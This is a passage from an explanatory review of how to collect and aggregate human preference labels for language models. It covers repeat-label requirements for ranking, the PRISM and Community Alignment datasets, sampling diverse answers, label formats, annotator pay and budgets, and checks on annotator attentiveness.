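Another option is to have every type of person label each item. Shirali and colleagues show that the average utility gap can then be recovered if choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, because the odds that a unanimous vote favours A over B depend on the sum of everyone's utility gaps. Five equally common types can represent the two camps, with three favouring A by 2 and two favouring B by 4. The sum is 3 × 2 − 2 × 4 = −2, so 88% of unanimous votes go to B. Dividing −2 by five gives the correct average of −0.4.

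But unanimous votes are rare when people disagree. In this example, about one panel in 540 would be unanimous, so a collector would need roughly 2,700 labels for each usable result. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any training loss of this direct kind that reaches the correct average must discard every item on which the types disagree.

They tested the method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on the HH data, with labels from three simulated types of labeler who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Reward models trained on pooled labels agreed with the true average utility on 89.6% of test pairs, and those trained on unanimous labels agreed on 93.9%. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. They sampled labels for each pair until all three types agreed, which costs nothing in a simulation but would be expensive with real people.

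A less wasteful approach is to train a separate reward model for each type of person and average the models' scores. This uses every label, including those from split panels, but it requires enough labels to fit each model and a way to tell which type each person belongs to.

### How many repeats a ranking needs

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculate how many repeat labels are enough to rank language models by average utility. In their set-up, a researcher picks a random person and one of that person's tasks, shows answers from two models, and collects d independent judgements of the same pair. The researcher then repeats this with other people and tasks. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and β is known and the same for everyone. The set-up assumes no link between different people's utilities, or between utilities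 on different tasks. The paper asks how large d must be for some finite number of people and tasks to give the correct ranking, when the smallest difference in average utility between any two models is Δ.

The obvious method is to estimate each person's utility gap from the share of comparisons each model wins, then average over people. The method caps its estimates at 1 because no true gap can be larger. When someone's true gap is 1, chance pushes some estimates below 1, but the cap stops any from going above it. This makes the average too low by an amount proportional to 1/√d, where d is the number of repeats per person. Adding people doesn't help because their errors all go in the same direction. Suppose slightly more than a third of people favour one model by 1 and the rest favour the other by 0.5. The first model is narrowly better on average, but the cap mostly affects its supporters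 and can reverse the ranking. Getting the bias below Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² repeats per person, so halving Δ quadruples the number.

Aiyer and Shao show that a different estimate needs far fewer. If a model wins W of d comparisons, the usual uncapped estimate of the utility gap is the logarithm of W / (d − W), divided by β. They replace the logarithm with a difference of harmonic numbers, H(W) − H(d − W), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0. With β = 1, the two estimates compare as follows:

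- For 3 wins in 4, the usual estimate is log 3 = 1.10. The harmonic estimate is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) − 1 = 0.83.
- For 4 wins in 4, the usual estimate is infinite, which makes an average impossible. The harmonic estimate is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 2.08.

The harmonic estimate can be far off for one person, but its average over many people is easy to predict. If p is the chance that someone chooses the first model, that person's true gap (times β) equals an infinite sum:

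[p − (1 − p)] + [p² − (1 − p)²] / 2 + [p³ − (1 − p)³] / 3 + …

The harmonic estimate's expected value equals the first d terms of this sum. The missing terms shrink geometrically as d grows, so on the order of log(1/Δ) repeats are enough. Halving Δ now adds a fixed number of repeats instead of quadrupling the number.

That fixed number can still be large when preferences are strong. At Δ = 0.1, the formula in the proof guarantees success with 21 repeats if β = 1, where nobody chooses their favourite more than 73% of the time. If β = 4, where that limit rises to 98%, the guarantee requires 425 repeats. These figures cover the worst case, and particular populations can need far fewer. The two-camp example has β = 4 and Δ = 0.1 once its utility gaps are rescaled to fit between −1 and 1. With four repeats, the harmonic estimate still puts A ahead by an average of 0.11 in the original units, but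 with twelve it puts B ahead.

No method can improve on log(1/Δ) repeats by more than a constant factor. With d repeats, we can estimate only the population averages of p, p² and so on up to p^d. The 60–40 and 50–50 populations have the same averages for p and p², so two labels per person can't distinguish them. A third label would, since 41.0% of people would choose A three times running in the first population and 44.1% in the second. Aiyer and Shao prove that for every d there are two populations that produce the same distribution of labels after d repeats but have opposite rankings. The largest difference in average utility that can go undetected in this way shrinks roughly geometrically with each extra repeat, so the number of repeats needed to detect a difference of Δ grows with log(1/Δ).

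A randomised version reduces the average number of repeats to a constant, however small Δ is. For each person and task, it draws a random number of labels to collect, usually one or two, and estimates only that many terms of the sum. It estimates the kth term from whether the person's first k labels all went the same way. It gives later terms extra weight because few people give enough labels to estimate them. A few people may still have to judge the same pair on the order of log(1/Δ) times.

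Aiyer and Shao compared the methods on a simulated population with β = 1 and sharply opposed preferences over five models. The table shows the smallest number of repeats, among those they tried, that gives the correct ranking given enough people.

| Smallest utility difference (Δ) | Capped estimates, averaged | Harmonic estimate | Randomised version, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
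| 0.015 | 512 | 4 | 1.84 |
| 0.005 | 4,096 | 8 | 2.14 |
| 0.002 | 24,576 | 12 | 2.24 |

One label was enough until the models became very close. The researchers also ran a more realistic test, grouping real LM Arena prompts into 30 clusters and estimating each model's utility in each cluster. With the real mix of prompts, one label was enough even at Δ = 0.005. Averaging the capped estimates failed only when the researchers shifted the mix almost all the way to one designed to be difficult, and it then needed 96 repeats. This is mildly reassuring for people who publish rankings, but the test measured differences between kinds of prompt rather than between individual users, who may disagree more sharply.

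With too few repeat labels for each combination of person and task, adding more combinations can make the final ranking less likely to be correct. In simulations of the difficult mix with 32 repeats, averaging capped estimates gave the correct ranking 2.8% of the time with 100,000 combinations and never with a million. The harmonic estimate was correct 60% of the time with 100,000 combinations and over 99.9% of the time with a million. The randomised version was correct only 9% and 64% of the time, respectively, because its individual estimates are noisier, but it used about 2.3 labels per combination instead of 32.

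### What existing datasets provide

LM Arena is a website where visitors enter a prompt and vote between the answers of two anonymous models. According to Aiyer and Shao, its January 2024 data held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Users rarely vote on the same comparison twice, since they usually enter a new prompt. PRISM's median of 19 labels per person and Community Alignment's 67 are also spread over different prompts. In Aiyer and Shao's theorem, a person who labels 67 different comparisons counts as giving one label on each.

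The results therefore call for quite different kinds of data:

| Result | Labels it concerns | What they allow |
|---|---|---|
| Gölz and colleagues, one label | One per person | No method can guarantee the best average utility |
| Gölz and colleagues, several labels | Several per person, on randomly drawn pairs of answers | The same limit, unless the method may choose an answer that loses every vote |
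| Shirali and colleagues, paired labels | Two by the same person, on the same or different items | An approximate correction |
| Shirali and colleagues, full panels | One from every type of person on each item | The exact average, but only from unanimous items |
| Aiyer and Shao | Independent repeats of one comparison by one person | The exact ranking |

Independent repeats are the hardest of these to collect. Someone who sees the same two answers four times in a row will probably remember their earlier choice and repeat it. If everyone did, each person would give four votes for A or four for B, and their harmonic estimate would be 2.08 or −2.08. Averaging these estimates would put A ahead, as the pooled vote does, but at four times the cost.

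Labels on different items avoid the memory problem, but they help only if a person's preferences carry over from one item to another. Someone who chooses the shorter answer on 60 of 67 different prompts probably has a strong preference for short answers. Aiyer and Shao's theorem excludes this kind of inference by design, so a collector who assumes some consistency across prompts may need far fewer repeats than the theorem suggests.

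### When preference strength matters

All of these methods for recovering the average infer how much people care from how consistently they choose, and that inference can be badly wrong. Someone who favours B by 4 units but clicks at random one time in five will choose B 89% of the time, and so will look like someone who favours it by only 2. If all of B's supporters in the original example clicked at random this often, the methods would put A ahead even with unlimited repeats. Conversely, someone who always picks the shorter answer out of habit will seem to care enormously about length. Aiyer and Shao's assumption that β is the same for everyone rules out both cases.

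Even with careful annotators, one person's 2 units of utility and another's 4 may not be on the same scale. Gölz and colleagues put everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, which lets them add the utilities together but doesn't show that people's scales match. Shirali and colleagues defend averaging on the grounds that choices reveal only differences in utility. Adding 10 to all of one person's utilities changes none of that person's choices, and it doesn't change which option has the highest average. But it could change who counts as worst off, so people's choices can't determine what a rule that protects the worst-off person would pick. Shirali and colleagues still consider the choice of rule a policy question, and they accept that in some cases people may not have a utility function at all.

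One label per person is enough to estimate which of two answers wins more votes, but that may not be the answer more people prefer. If 52% of people favour A by half a unit of utility and 48% favour B by 4 units, A wins only 33% of votes, because its supporters care little and often choose B by chance, while B's supporters care a lot and rarely choose A. One label per person is also enough to rank two answers by average utility if people's utility gaps are spread symmetrically around their average.

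Serving each user separately doesn't require comparing how strongly different people feel either. The system only has to find which answer each user prefers, and that takes fewer labels. If someone favours A by 2 units, a single label will be for A 88% of the time, and the majority of three independent labels will be for A 96% of the time. But these labels cover only one comparison, and users will mostly ask about things they have never labelled.

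## Choosing the prompts and answers that people compare

The few prompts a person labels have to represent everything they will later ask, so it matters who writes the prompts. Prompts that annotators write themselves cover what they care about, but two people rarely ask the same thing. If the collector writes the prompts and shows everyone the same answers, two people's labels can be compared directly, but the prompts may not interest anybody. PRISM uses prompts that people wrote themselves, and Community Alignment mixes the two kinds. The answers must be chosen just as carefully, because people can only express preferences about the ways in which the answers differ.

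### PRISM: prompts that people write themselves

Kirk and colleagues asked each of PRISM's 1,500 participants to hold six conversations, two of each kind:

- Unguided conversations could be about anything.
- Values-guided conversations were about something important to the participant, such as work, religion or family.
- Controversy-guided conversations were about something on which people in the participant's community, culture or country would disagree.

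The participant wrote an opening prompt and scored answers from up to four of the 21 models on the hidden 1-to-100 scale. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, giving two answers to each new message for the participant to score. Conversations lasted 3.4 turns on average.

Before the conversations, participants filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they would like a language model to behave. They also rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity. After each conversation, they rated how much the same qualities had mattered to their choice of model. The two ratings correlated only weakly, which suggests that asking people what they want is a poor substitute for watching them choose. Kirk and colleagues caution that the topic, the models and the design of the task may partly explain the weak correlation.

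PRISM contains 8,011 conversations, 27,172 sets of answers and 68,371 scored answers. The average participant had 5.3 conversations and scored 46 answers in 18 sets. About 13 of those sets came from later turns, where both answers were from the same model, so the average participant compared answers from different models only about five times. Answers from the same model resembled each other more than answers from different models did, and their scores were closer together.

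PRISM didn't deliberately give participants the same items to judge, but some happened to ask the same question. Seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists, and their preferences differed even though the question was the same. But they didn't all judge the same answers. If each person sees four of 21 models at random, two people who ask the same question have only a 15% chance of seeing at least two models in common, and those models would probably word their answers differently each time.

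When people don't rate the same items, their tastes are hard to separate from the subjects they chose. Kirk and colleagues give the example of men asking more questions about aliens, a subject on which GPT-4 might be weak. Men would then give GPT-4 lower scores even if they wanted the same answers as everyone else. The subject did affect rankings in practice, since Zephyr-7B ranked high in conversations about controversies and low in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

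The subjects participants choose are also informative. Older participants talked about elections and travel more than younger ones did, and people outside the United States asked about abortion less often than Americans did. A collector who writes all the prompts does not get this information.

### Community Alignment: adding shared prompts

Zhang and colleagues reported almost 200,000 comparisons in their July 2025 preprint on Community Alignment. They ran a second round of collection that autumn, and the version they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026 has 233,319. Its 3,603 annotators live in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

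Zhang and colleagues describe a procedure in which annotators first worked on prompts supplied by the researchers, then wrote their own. Each conversation had two to four turns, and the annotator wrote every prompt after the first. At each turn, the annotator picked the best of four answers. Annotators were told to rely on their own opinion and not consider what the company might value, which keeps guidelines from replacing their preferences.

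The median annotator completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons. Each comparison gives three pairs with a known preference, for a total of 201. Only the first turn of a conversation can be a shared item, so someone with 26 conversations can have labelled at most 26 shared items.

At least ten annotators labeled each of 2,582 shared items. These items account for at least 25,820 labels, or 11% of the dataset and about seven per annotator. Ten people form 45 pairs, so the items allow at least 116,190 comparisons between two people's choices. The researchers prepared only 1,146 prompts in English and had them translated, so the 2,582 items must include translations or different sets of answers to the same prompt. Annotators in different countries may therefore have few or no items in common.

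The shared prompts in Community Alignment also leave out many of the subjects on which people disagree most, subjects that PRISM deliberately looked for. Community Alignment's researchers had a language model write the prompts and told it to avoid politics, physical and mental health, hate speech and human rights, among other subjects. That left everyday uses such as writing help, recommendations, planning and life advice. Annotators could bring up religion or politics in their own prompts, but those labels are no easier to compare between people than PRISM's.

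| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the prompts | Participants | Researchers and annotators |
| Conversations per person | 5.3 on average | 26 (median) |
| Sets of answers judged per person | 18 on average | 67 (median) |
| Answers per set | Up to four, then two | Four |
| Label | A score for each answer | The best answer |
| Prompts with ten or more annotators | None by design | 2,582 |

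### When the answers are too alike

For the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss", suppose everyone values warmth and also adds a personal weight to the score of any religious answer. Ana's weight is +2 and Ben's is −2.

If both answers are secular and one is warmer by 0.5 points, the personal weights don't enter either score, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives Ana and Ben the same 62% chance of choosing the warmer answer. If both answers are religious, each person's weight is added to both scores and cancels out, so the chance is still 62%. A hundred such labels from each of them would show how much they value warmth but not whether they want religious answers.

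When two answers are equally warm but one is religious and the other secular, Ana chooses the religious one 88% of the time and Ben chooses it 12% of the time. If a new annotator were equally likely to be like Ana or like Ben, we could guess which from a single label on this pair and be right 88% of the time.

Collectors sometimes remove a difference between answers on purpose. Kirk and colleagues told PRISM's models to answer in 50 words or fewer, partly so that length wouldn't influence the scores. This makes other preferences easier to see, but researchers can't learn much from PRISM about who likes long answers, even though length was one of the most common causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

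More often, the answers are alike because language models tend to answer similarly. Zhang and colleagues first surveyed 15,000 people, separate from the 3,603 annotators, to measure how much people's preferences vary. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and picked the best of four answers. One was the default answer from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the researchers had selected the other three to differ in values. Most of the prompts concerned one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey. The first contrasts traditional values, such as religion and family ties, with secular-rational ones. The second contrasts survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, with self-expression.

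People in all five countries varied widely on both dimensions. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to judge which values the answers expressed. In English, nearly all the models gave secular answers that favoured self-expression, and their positions matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

That figure probably understates the models' popularity, because the analysis leaves out every case where someone chose the default Llama answer. Americans picked that answer 61% of the time and Indians 35%, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. But if all four answers resemble the usual one, collectors can't tell from the labels who would have preferred something else.

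Raising a model's temperature, which makes its word choices more random, didn't reliably produce answers with more varied values. Even at a high temperature, a set of four answers from one model included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time, averaged over the models. At the 15% rate, a typical Community Alignment annotator would have had a traditional answer to choose in about ten of their 67 comparisons.

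### Negatively correlated sampling

The usual method requests each answer separately, so nothing stops the model from giving nearly the same answer four times. Zhang and colleagues propose making similar answers less likely to appear together, which they call negatively correlated sampling. Their version requires only a change to the request:

1. The collector sends the prompt to one model and asks for several answers "that represent diverse values" in a single reply.
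2. The model writes the answers one after another, so each can depend on those before it. A religious first answer makes a second religious answer less likely.
3. Software splits the reply into separate answers at markers that the model was told to include.

For Community Alignment, the researchers also told the model to make each answer self-contained and to leave out openings that name a point of view. Annotators see three answers written this way and one default answer in the first turn, then four written this way in later turns. Including the default lets annotators show whether they prefer an alternative to what they would normally get.

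One of the paper's examples is the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" When the researchers requested four answers separately, GPT-4o began every one with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When they used negatively correlated sampling, one answer suggested that the user might need a break, another offered to talk through the task, a third recommended starting with five minutes of work, and the last said that life isn't all about productivity. Researchers can learn much more about a person's preferences from a choice among the second set of answers.

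Across models, the new method raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%. At those rates, a typical annotator making 67 comparisons would see a traditional answer about 40 times instead of 10.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether more varied answers make preferences easier to learn. They took the opening prompts from PRISM and prepared three datasets, with answers sampled separately from one model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated answers from one model. GPT-4o then acted as an annotator who always prefers a particular value. After training on its choices, the researchers measured how often the new model's answers expressed that value more strongly than the original model's. A result of 50% means that training had no effect. For Llama-3.1-8B with supervised fine-tuning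 followed by DPO, the results were:

| Preferred value | One model, separate answers | 21 models, separate answers | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Using 21 models helped a little with traditional and survival values, but asking one model for varied answers helped much more. The varied answers also improved results with most of the other training methods tested. One exception was when the smaller model was given ten examples of survival-oriented choices in its prompt. It did worse with the varied answers (43%) than with PRISM's original ones (49%).

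These results are stronger evidence against the usual method than for the new one. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the trained models, so the labels were far more consistent with the test than real people's would be. If training fails even with such consistent labels, the answers probably don't contain the information it needs. Zhang and colleagues tested only two dimensions of values, so, as they acknowledge, it is less clear whether the new answers also reveal other preferences. Asking for diverse values doesn't guarantee that answers will differ in length, format or technical level, so a collector interested in those differences would have to ask for them specifically.

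Varied answers can also differ in too many ways at once. If the religious answer is always the longest, an annotator who keeps choosing it may like religious answers or just long ones. The collector can separate these two preferences by making the religious answer longer on some prompts and shorter on others.

Another option is to select answers that differ from each other from a large pool. *CommunityBench* (2026) does this with Reddit comments. It removes near-duplicates, then repeatedly picks a comment that is relevant to the request but unlike those already picked. The comments in the final set must vary in popularity and emotional tone, and no two can be too similar. This method provides answers written by people, but it only works where a pool of such answers exists.

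### Label formats and the time they take

The format of the label determines how much we learn once someone has read the answers. We can compare formats by counting the possible results of each and expressing that count in bits. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no reply when yes and no are equally likely.

| Format | Answers read | Possible results | Maximum bits | Maximum per answer read |
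|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice between two | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Eight-point graded choice between two | 2 | 8 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Best of four | 4 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Full ranking of four, no ties | 4 | 24 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| Five-point score for each of four | 4 | 625 | 9.3 | 2.3 |

Real labels carry less information than this because people are inconsistent and don't use all the points on a scale equally often. If 88% of someone's choices match their real preference, a forced choice gives 0.47 bits about that preference. If both answers share the trait we want to learn about, no format in the table gives any information about it.

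#### Choices and rankings

The last column of the table is a fair guide to information per minute only if time depends mainly on how many answers people read. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) offers some support for this. Its participants took longer per round to order a list than to choose between two options, but the time per option didn't differ significantly. If the same holds for language model answers, ranking four answers could give up to twice as much information per minute as two forced choices, while picking the best of four would have no advantage. Ranking's advantage could be smaller for long answers, because people may have to reread them to decide which is third and which is fourth.

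In a graded choice, people mark which of two answers is better and by how much. A scale with an even number of points rules out ties. The extra information often goes unused. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which shares its title with Liu and colleagues' paper, notes that developers have reduced even eight-point choices to a win or loss before training a reward model. Collectors who plan to do the same have little reason to ask for the grade.

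*ResponseRank* infers how strong a preference is from metadata recorded with the responses, which takes none of the annotator's time. The paper also lists more direct methods, all of which require extra effort from the annotator. Annotators can move a slider, state the strength in words, or look at two comparisons and judge the one they find easier.

#### Scores

Kirk and colleagues chose scores for PRISM partly because scores can be turned into rankings, but not the reverse. However, comparisons derived from scores can contain more errors than direct comparisons. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reports seven tasks in which some crowdworkers compared items and others scored them. The derived comparisons had more errors in six of the seven tasks, and their average error rate was 29%, against 24% for direct comparisons. Comparing was also faster in every task, with median times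 between 27% and 56% shorter.

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), an earlier version of the work, suggests that people don't compare two things by first scoring each one. If so, scores and choices come from different mental processes, and a collector who wants to predict choices should probably ask people to choose.

But the times are for whole tasks, and scorers may have produced more data. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) describes one of the tasks, in which workers either judged which of two pairs of cities was farther apart or estimated the distances for all 16 pairs. Sixteen estimates give 120 pairwise comparisons, so scoring may still have given more information per minute despite the errors. Distances also have correct answers, which preferences don't.

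Finer rating scales seem to help if they don't slow people down too much. *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes* (2026) calculates from film ratings that a five-point rating carries 1.73 times as much information as a like or dislike, so it would be worth using if it took less than 73% more time. The calculation assumes that both formats are equally noisy, which may overstate the finer scale's advantage.

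Scores also show whether a person liked any of the answers, which choices can't show. People use the scale differently, but annotator IDs let an analyst compare each score with the same person's other scores. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) shows why combining scores with comparisons can be useful. Once someone has compared A with B, a rating of B also tells us something about A.

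#### Written reasons and marked passages

A choice between two long answers doesn't show what the person liked about the winner. Community Alignment has written reasons for 44% of its comparisons, such as one annotator's remark that an answer gave "measured advice". PRISM asked for comments only once per conversation, and they averaged 29 words. Typing 29 words takes about 45 seconds at 40 words a minute, not counting time to think. That adds a lot of time to a quick choice between short answers, but not much to a choice that already takes several minutes.

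Marking passages can be quicker than writing. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators who only chose between two long answers took 419 seconds per pair. Those who also marked the passages they liked and disliked, and described what was good or bad about them, took 455 seconds, only 9% longer, because most of the work was reading the answers and thinking about them.

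A language model then rewrote the disliked passages, and each rewrite gave a new pair for training. Each comparison produced 10.4 pairs on average instead of one, so the paper calls the method more than nine times faster per pair. That overstates how much more we learn about the person, because the annotator never judged the rewrites and might not have preferred them. The marks are still valuable as data about individuals. If Ana marks the religious sentence in a long answer as the part she likes, a collector no longer has to guess whether she chose the answer for its religious content or its length.

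None of these experiments compares all the formats on language model answers, and *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes* reports that no public randomised experiment is known to vary both the length and the scale of a feedback questionnaire. A collector can run a small experiment to compare formats before committing the budget. It would randomly assign annotators to different formats for the same items, record how long they take, and check which format best predicts their later choices per minute spent.

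## Recruiting people, paying them and checking their work

The cost of a preference dataset has two parts. One grows with the number of labels and mostly pays for the time people spend reading answers and choosing between them. The other grows with the number of people. Before anyone gives a first useful label, the collector has to find and screen them, get their consent, explain the task and usually ask some questions about them. Some people then drop out or fail the checks, and the money spent on them is lost. So:

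total cost = labels × cost per label + people who start × cost per person

The cost of adding an annotator is spread over all the labels that person gives, so it adds much more to the cost of each label if they give 20 than if they give 5,000. Collectors who pool labels can use a small team and almost ignore this cost, but those who want to know about thousands of individual people have to pay it for each of them.

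### What collectors have paid

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes pooled collection by fewer than 20 trained annotators, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. That is roughly 100,000 labels, or about 5,000 per annotator. Each label took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost between $0.10 and $0.70. Some of the annotators were authors who took no pay, so the real cost was probably higher. At five minutes a label, an annotator would earn only $8.40 an hour even if they received the full $0.70.

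PRISM's 1,500 participants earned £9 an hour. Kirk and colleagues estimate the total cost at about £14,850, or £9.90 per person. That is about 55p for each of the 27,172 sets of answers, near the top of Skywork's price range, but the 55p also covers the profile survey, writing the prompts and scoring up to four answers at a time. The estimate is based on hourly pay, so it leaves out the researchers' time and the cost of building the interface. The consent form gave an expected time of 55 to 65 minutes, and the average was 70. At £9 an hour, ten extra minutes for each of 1,500 people would cost £2,250.

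For Community Alignment, a data-labelling company set hourly rates of $28 to $90, depending on the annotator's country and education. The price per label depends on how long each label takes. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) timed 21 people who each judged 100 items in each of two datasets. They averaged just under a minute per judgement, not counting pauses of more than 30 seconds. At one minute each, Community Alignment's comparisons would cost $0.47 to $1.50, and the whole dataset about $109,000 to $350,000. The true cost is probably higher, because annotators had to read four answers and often had to write prompts and reasons.

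Simple choices can be much cheaper. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers $1.45 for a survey of 20 two-way choices, about 7 cents each. The researchers expected it to take ten minutes, which works out to $8.70 an hour. Unlike hourly pay, a fixed price rewards rushing. Someone who finishes in three minutes earns $29 an hour, while someone who takes fifteen earns $5.80, less than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

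| Collection | People | Pay or price | Cost per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Fewer than 20 | Priced per label | $0.10–0.70 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | £9 an hour | About £0.55 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | $28–90 an hour | $0.47–1.50 if each takes a minute |
| *MERIT* survey | One short survey per worker | $1.45 per survey | About $0.07 |

Asking people to explain their judgements makes labels more expensive. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, people who went back over each item and explained their thinking aloud took about six minutes per item in total. At $12 an hour, that raises the cost of a judgement from about 19 cents to more than a dollar. But the explanations were also the most useful information for simulating each person's later judgements, so the cheapest labels may not be the best value.

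The NeurIPS conference expects data workers to earn at least the minimum wage of the data collector's country, according to the ethics checklist in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), so hiring workers in a country with lower wages doesn't reduce the minimum they must be paid. *I understand your perspective* (2026), a study of persuasive messages, paid its 40 American annotators £12 an hour, about twice the US federal minimum wage.

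### A budget for 100,000 labels

Suppose a collector wants 100,000 labels and can get them from 20 people or from 5,000. We can compare the two with a few assumptions:

- Everyone earns $12 an hour and takes one minute per label, so a label costs $0.20.
- Each person spends 40 paid minutes getting started. Consent and instructions take 5 minutes, a profile survey takes 10, and practice tasks take 25. This costs $8.
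- Staff time for recruiting each person and answering questions costs another $2.
- One person in ten leaves or fails the checks after getting started, before giving any usable labels.

| | 20 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Labels per person | 5,000 | 20 |
| People who start | 23 | 5,556 |
| Cost of getting people started | $230 | $55,560 |
| Cost of labels | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $20,230 | $75,560 |
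| Cost per label | $0.20 | $0.76 |

The larger group costs almost four times as much, and nearly three-quarters of that money pays for people's first 40 minutes. Without the assumed practice tasks, the larger group would cost about $48,000. A small professional team would probably need more than 25 minutes of training, and an extra week for each person would raise its total to about $31,000. With both changes, the larger group would cost only about 50% more than the professional team.

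The practice time in this budget is close to what Community Alignment required. Each of its annotators first completed ten training conversations. At the dataset's usual conversation length, these would contain about 26 comparisons, which is a lot of practice when the median annotator contributed 67.

At these prices, finding and preparing a person costs as much as about 56 of their labels. If each person provides fewer labels than that, most of the budget goes on this initial work. The best way to divide a budget also depends on how much information each extra label adds, which the next section covers.

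One practical advantage of large groups is speed, because their members can work at the same time. In the budget above, each member of the small team has 83 hours of labelling to do, while each member of the large group has 20 minutes. PRISM's collection took one month. Community Alignment's two rounds lasted about six and a half weeks in total and produced around 36,000 comparisons a week, at least twelve times Skywork's rate.

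### Finding the right people

Platforms can supply thousands of people quickly, but only from those who have signed up. Kirk and colleagues required PRISM's participants to speak fluent English and to live in the country where they were born. On Prolific, 100,585 people met both conditions. More than two-thirds of them were in the United States or the United Kingdom, and all 6,584 of those in Africa were in South Africa. They set up 33 separate studies, most of them for a single country, so that people from the largest countries wouldn't take all the places, but this couldn't add people from African countries where Prolific had no eligible participants.

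Inviting the right mix of people doesn't guarantee that they will do the work. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues set targets for age, gender, ethnicity and education. Their vendor could usually invite people who matched, but fewer people in some groups completed the tasks. Annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the software that staff helped them by video call, and many of their annotations still arrived late or incomplete. In India, 69% of annotators were men. The instructions were in English in all five countries, which made it harder to recruit people with less education outside the United States.

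The researchers ran the second round partly to fill these gaps, then selected a subset of 2,215 of the 3,603 annotators, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. A similar subset, limited to people with at least ten conversations, contains 1,850. A researcher who needs both a balanced sample and a reasonable history for each person can therefore use about half of the people the project paid, which nearly doubles the cost per usable person. Neither subset is balanced by education.

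### Checking work without an answer key

When questions have correct answers, a collector can mix in some with known answers and remove anyone who gets too many of those wrong. But on matters of taste, this test also removes careful people who disagree with the majority, as HelpSteer2's agreement filter does.

*HPSv3* (2025), which collected preferences between images, shows how strong this effect can be. Twenty professional artists first judged 600 pairs of images. To take part, new annotators had to match the artists' verdict on at least 16 of 20 randomly chosen pairs. Someone clicking at random would pass about 0.6% of the time, so the test is very good at keeping out careless people. But a careful person whose taste matches the artists' on 70% of pairs would fail about three times in four, and one who matches them on 80% would still fail 37% of the time. Between 9 and 19 people then judged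 each pair, and for most of the data the researchers trained only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement was above 95%. This suits a pooled model of what most people find attractive, but it removes most of the evidence about people whose tastes differ.

#### Attention checks and written reasons

A fair attention check has an answer that anyone who has read the prompt would choose, whatever their tastes or values. In Community Alignment's version, the prompt might ask for an essay for a school science project. One response is an essay, and the others are a recipe, a joke and a response about booking a cruise.

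These checks made up 9.4% of the training tasks, and the researchers removed anyone who failed two or more. Each person did ten training tasks, so the average annotator saw only about one check and couldn't have failed two. The stricter test applied to groups of 500 annotators from the same country and language. Each group had to pass at least 85% of its checks before moving on to the main task. This protects the average quality of the data, but a group can pass while containing dozens of people who aren't reading. That matters for a personalised model because the labels misrepresent each of those people's preferences.

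More checks per person would help, but the pass mark matters too. The *MERIT* survey included ten checks and kept workers who passed at least seven. If each check was a two-way choice, someone clicking at random would get seven or more right about 17% of the time. Raising the pass mark to nine would cut this to about 1%, and few attentive people would fail if the checks were obvious. If the ten checks were among the survey's 20 questions, they doubled the price of each real preference to about 15 cents.

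Written reasons allow a more detailed check. Zhang and colleagues asked for reasons throughout the training and for 28% of the labels after it. Auditors rated a sample of the reasons as low, medium or high quality, and the project removed people who repeatedly gave poor ones. An auditor can check whether a reason refers to something in the chosen answer even if they disagree with the choice. But auditors may favour people who write well. The reasons had to be in English, so someone with clear preferences and weak English could look careless.

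The project removed more than 350 people for failing several checks. Most were probably careless, but we can't tell how many simply explained themselves badly.

#### Timing, order and repeats

Software can record how long each label takes at almost no cost. PRISM's answers averaged 89 words, so reading a set of four (about 356 words) takes about a minute and a half at 240 words a minute. Anyone who scores all four in ten seconds can't have read more than a fraction of them. Any minimum time should depend on the length of the answers, because ten seconds may be plenty for two short ones. Timing misses people who leave the page open while doing something else. Some quick choices are also real preferences, since a person who dislikes an answer's first sentence may not need to read the rest.

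Shuffling the order of the answers is another easy way to check people's work. Someone who still picks the answer on the left in 45 of 50 comparisons almost certainly isn't comparing them. When people label the same pair twice, it works best to switch the order the second time, so that a person who always clicks on the left contradicts themselves.

All of these tests are fair to people with unusual tastes because they compare people's responses with the text they had to read or with their own earlier choices. But someone who always picks the shortest answer without reading anything would pass the order and repeat tests, and only a check on whether they read the text could catch that.

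#### Modelling attentiveness

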